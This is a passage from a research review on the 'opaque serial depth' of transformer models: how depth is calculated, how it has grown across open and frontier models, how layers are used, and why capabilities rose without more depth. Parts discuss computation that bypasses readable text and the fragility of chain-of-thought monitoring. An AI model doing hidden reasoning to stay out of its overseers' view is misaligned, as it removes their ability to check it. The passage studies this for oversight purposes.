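### How slowly depth has grown

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17).

A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width adds 320 and doubling the context adds 80, but doubling the number of layers adds 6,880. Models are usually made larger mostly by adding width or expert blocks, so their depth grows little.

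Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is about twice as deep. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and models keep their current proportions.

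Depth also grows slowly in the Gemma models. By the original count, Gemma 3 27B is 2.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B, with 27 times as many parameters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied the automatic program to the next generation and found a depth of 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, slightly less than the 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B, despite a longer context.

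Two recent open models are much deeper per layer. Kimi K3 uses recurrent layers related to Gated DeltaNet, which take more sequential steps than attention even in their parallel form. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers, which adds about 200 levels in each of its 61 layers, or about 12,200 in total. Each rescaling involves only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their measure that a trivial operation on the longest path counts as much as an important one.

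### What would make models much deeper

The two versions of opaque serial depth differ most in how they decide what a person can interpret. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgment, and suggest testing whether the intermediate states answer questions about the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. They count an output as interpretable under three conditions:

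- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material, such as text or code, at that point.
- The model has not gained new kinds of output since then, such as continuous vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change the depth this rule gives, even if it makes the written reasoning unreadable. A low depth therefore limits how much sequential work a model can do between tokens, but does not guarantee that a person can understand the tokens.

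An ordinary transformer with an opaque serial depth of 6,880 has that depth whether it writes ten tokens or 10,000. Full-bandwidth transformers, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026, carry vectors from one pass to the next alongside the tokens, according to Sheffield and colleagues. A path can then run through every pass without going through text, and over 10,000 tokens its length would be about 69 million. The TC0 limit would no longer apply to the whole run, as it does not for a chain of thought, but the model would not have to write out its intermediate results.

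A large depth figure can overstate how much of a model's computation is hidden. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both vectors and tokens from one revision to the next. If the vectors count as opaque, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. They then restricted the vectors to information about the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on their benchmarks. Most of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. If the vectors count as interpretable, the ratio falls to 1.1.

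Looped transformers are an intermediate case. Running a block of 60 layers twice gives the same depth as 120 separate layers, but a developer can easily add depth by running the block more times. In September 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this technique, called "recurrent depth". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported fears that it was a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

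Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X on September 2. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as writing that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". In a Chinese translation of the post, published in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he also says that monitoring chains of thought is fragile and becoming less reliable, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

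The quoted sentence doesn't give either model's depth or how OpenAI counts it, and it is also compatible with a loop that runs only a few times. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. A doubling would matter for some tasks. With 160 layers instead of 80, a model can follow twice as many sequential steps, and the pairing construction for permutations gets 38 rounds instead of 18. But a factor of two since 2023 is small compared with the growth in what models can do.

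### How models use the layers they have

A model can also have layers that contribute little. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) cites nine earlier studies that concluded that language models use their depth inefficiently, including one by Csordás and colleagues (2025). These studies found that many layers were redundant or changed the vectors only slightly.

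Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which layers could work together. Each layer could build on the last to form more abstract concepts. The layers could instead take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer. Or they could make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel in the running sum. If the errors of L layers are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/L, so doubling the number of layers halves the expected squared error.

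Measuring how far each layer rotates the vector at a token helps show which description fits. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between rotated it by similar, much smaller angles. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The middle layers hardly rotated the vectors at the remaining tokens, which were mostly the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This suggests that the extra layers don't add new stages of reasoning, because the early layers should then have behaved as they do in shallower models.

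Successive changes also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which suggests averaging more than it suggests a smooth path. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not decisive alone, and use small artificial networks to support their interpretation. They also fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to the losses of about 200 models from an earlier study. The depth term fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, close to the −1 expected from averaging.

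These results are averages over ordinary documents, so they could easily miss the few tokens that require a chain of dependent steps. The two-hop questions and the models trained on permutations show that layers can build on earlier results in order. A model can therefore average on most tokens and still compose steps on others.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined differences between tokens in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used a variant of the logit lens that applies a trained correction to each layer before scoring possible next tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens had the highest score more than 75% of the time after the first layer, and about a third of the time after the last. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer.

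The final choice appeared in earlier layers for punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs. In an answer to a factual question, such as "New York City", the first token took more layers than the later ones, which are easy to predict once "New" is in the text.

On multiple-choice questions, the models first gave high scores to all the permitted answers, usually in the first half of their layers, and chose between them in the second half. The researchers confirmed this division with activation patching, copying a vector from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on a question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it in a late layer.

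Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. The patching result is good evidence that the two stages exist, but an answer readable in an early layer may still be tentative. All four models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results do not show how much of its depth a current frontier model uses.

Adding layers can still help, even if most of them do similar work. Vegesna and Dahal found that language models kept improving as they added layers, up to 128, and argue that developers should build much deeper models. Because they kept the width fixed, their deeper models also had more parameters, so the improvement could come from longer chains of computation, greater size, or both.

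### How ability can rise without more depth

The best-supported explanation is that something other than depth limited earlier models. The experiments on multiplication and permutations showed that training alone can greatly increase what a fixed number of layers achieves. But those experiments involved single tasks, and it is less clear which parts of general training have the same effect on frontier models.

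OpenAI has published the loss of its models after pretraining, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of new text, and so its average performance in a single pass. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. At the rate that Ward and colleagues estimate, the time horizon would have grown more than sixfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Better prediction of ordinary text does not seem to explain that growth, so training after pretraining is a likely source. For the newest models, better pretraining may contribute more. The loss figures are uncertain because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and the test data were limited.

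Small gains in reliability can also greatly extend the time horizon. Suppose a question requires k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, it answers correctly with probability p^k. Its chance of a correct answer falls to 50% between six and seven steps at p = 0.90, and between 13 and 14 at p = 0.95. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps at that 50% threshold, as long as the model has enough layers for them. The averaging that Liu and colleagues describe would reduce these errors, although they did not test it on multi-step questions.

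Models may also replace steps with memory. A model that has stored the answer to 12 × 15 needs one lookup where a person would do several calculations. According to Vegesna and Dahal, developers have increased parameter counts and datasets by orders of magnitude since GPT-3 while depth stayed the same, so newer models can store many more such results. Ward and colleagues accept that their benchmarks partly measure recall, but do not estimate how much of the trend recall explains. Models can also make better use of parallel computation, as the gains from filler tokens suggest.

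The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare successive models on questions with a known number of dependent steps and no memorized shortcuts. Greenblatt's questions that link several facts nearly meet these conditions. From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose steeply on chains of two or three lookups but stayed close to chance on chains of four, so the results provide no evidence that newer models can follow long chains in a single pass.
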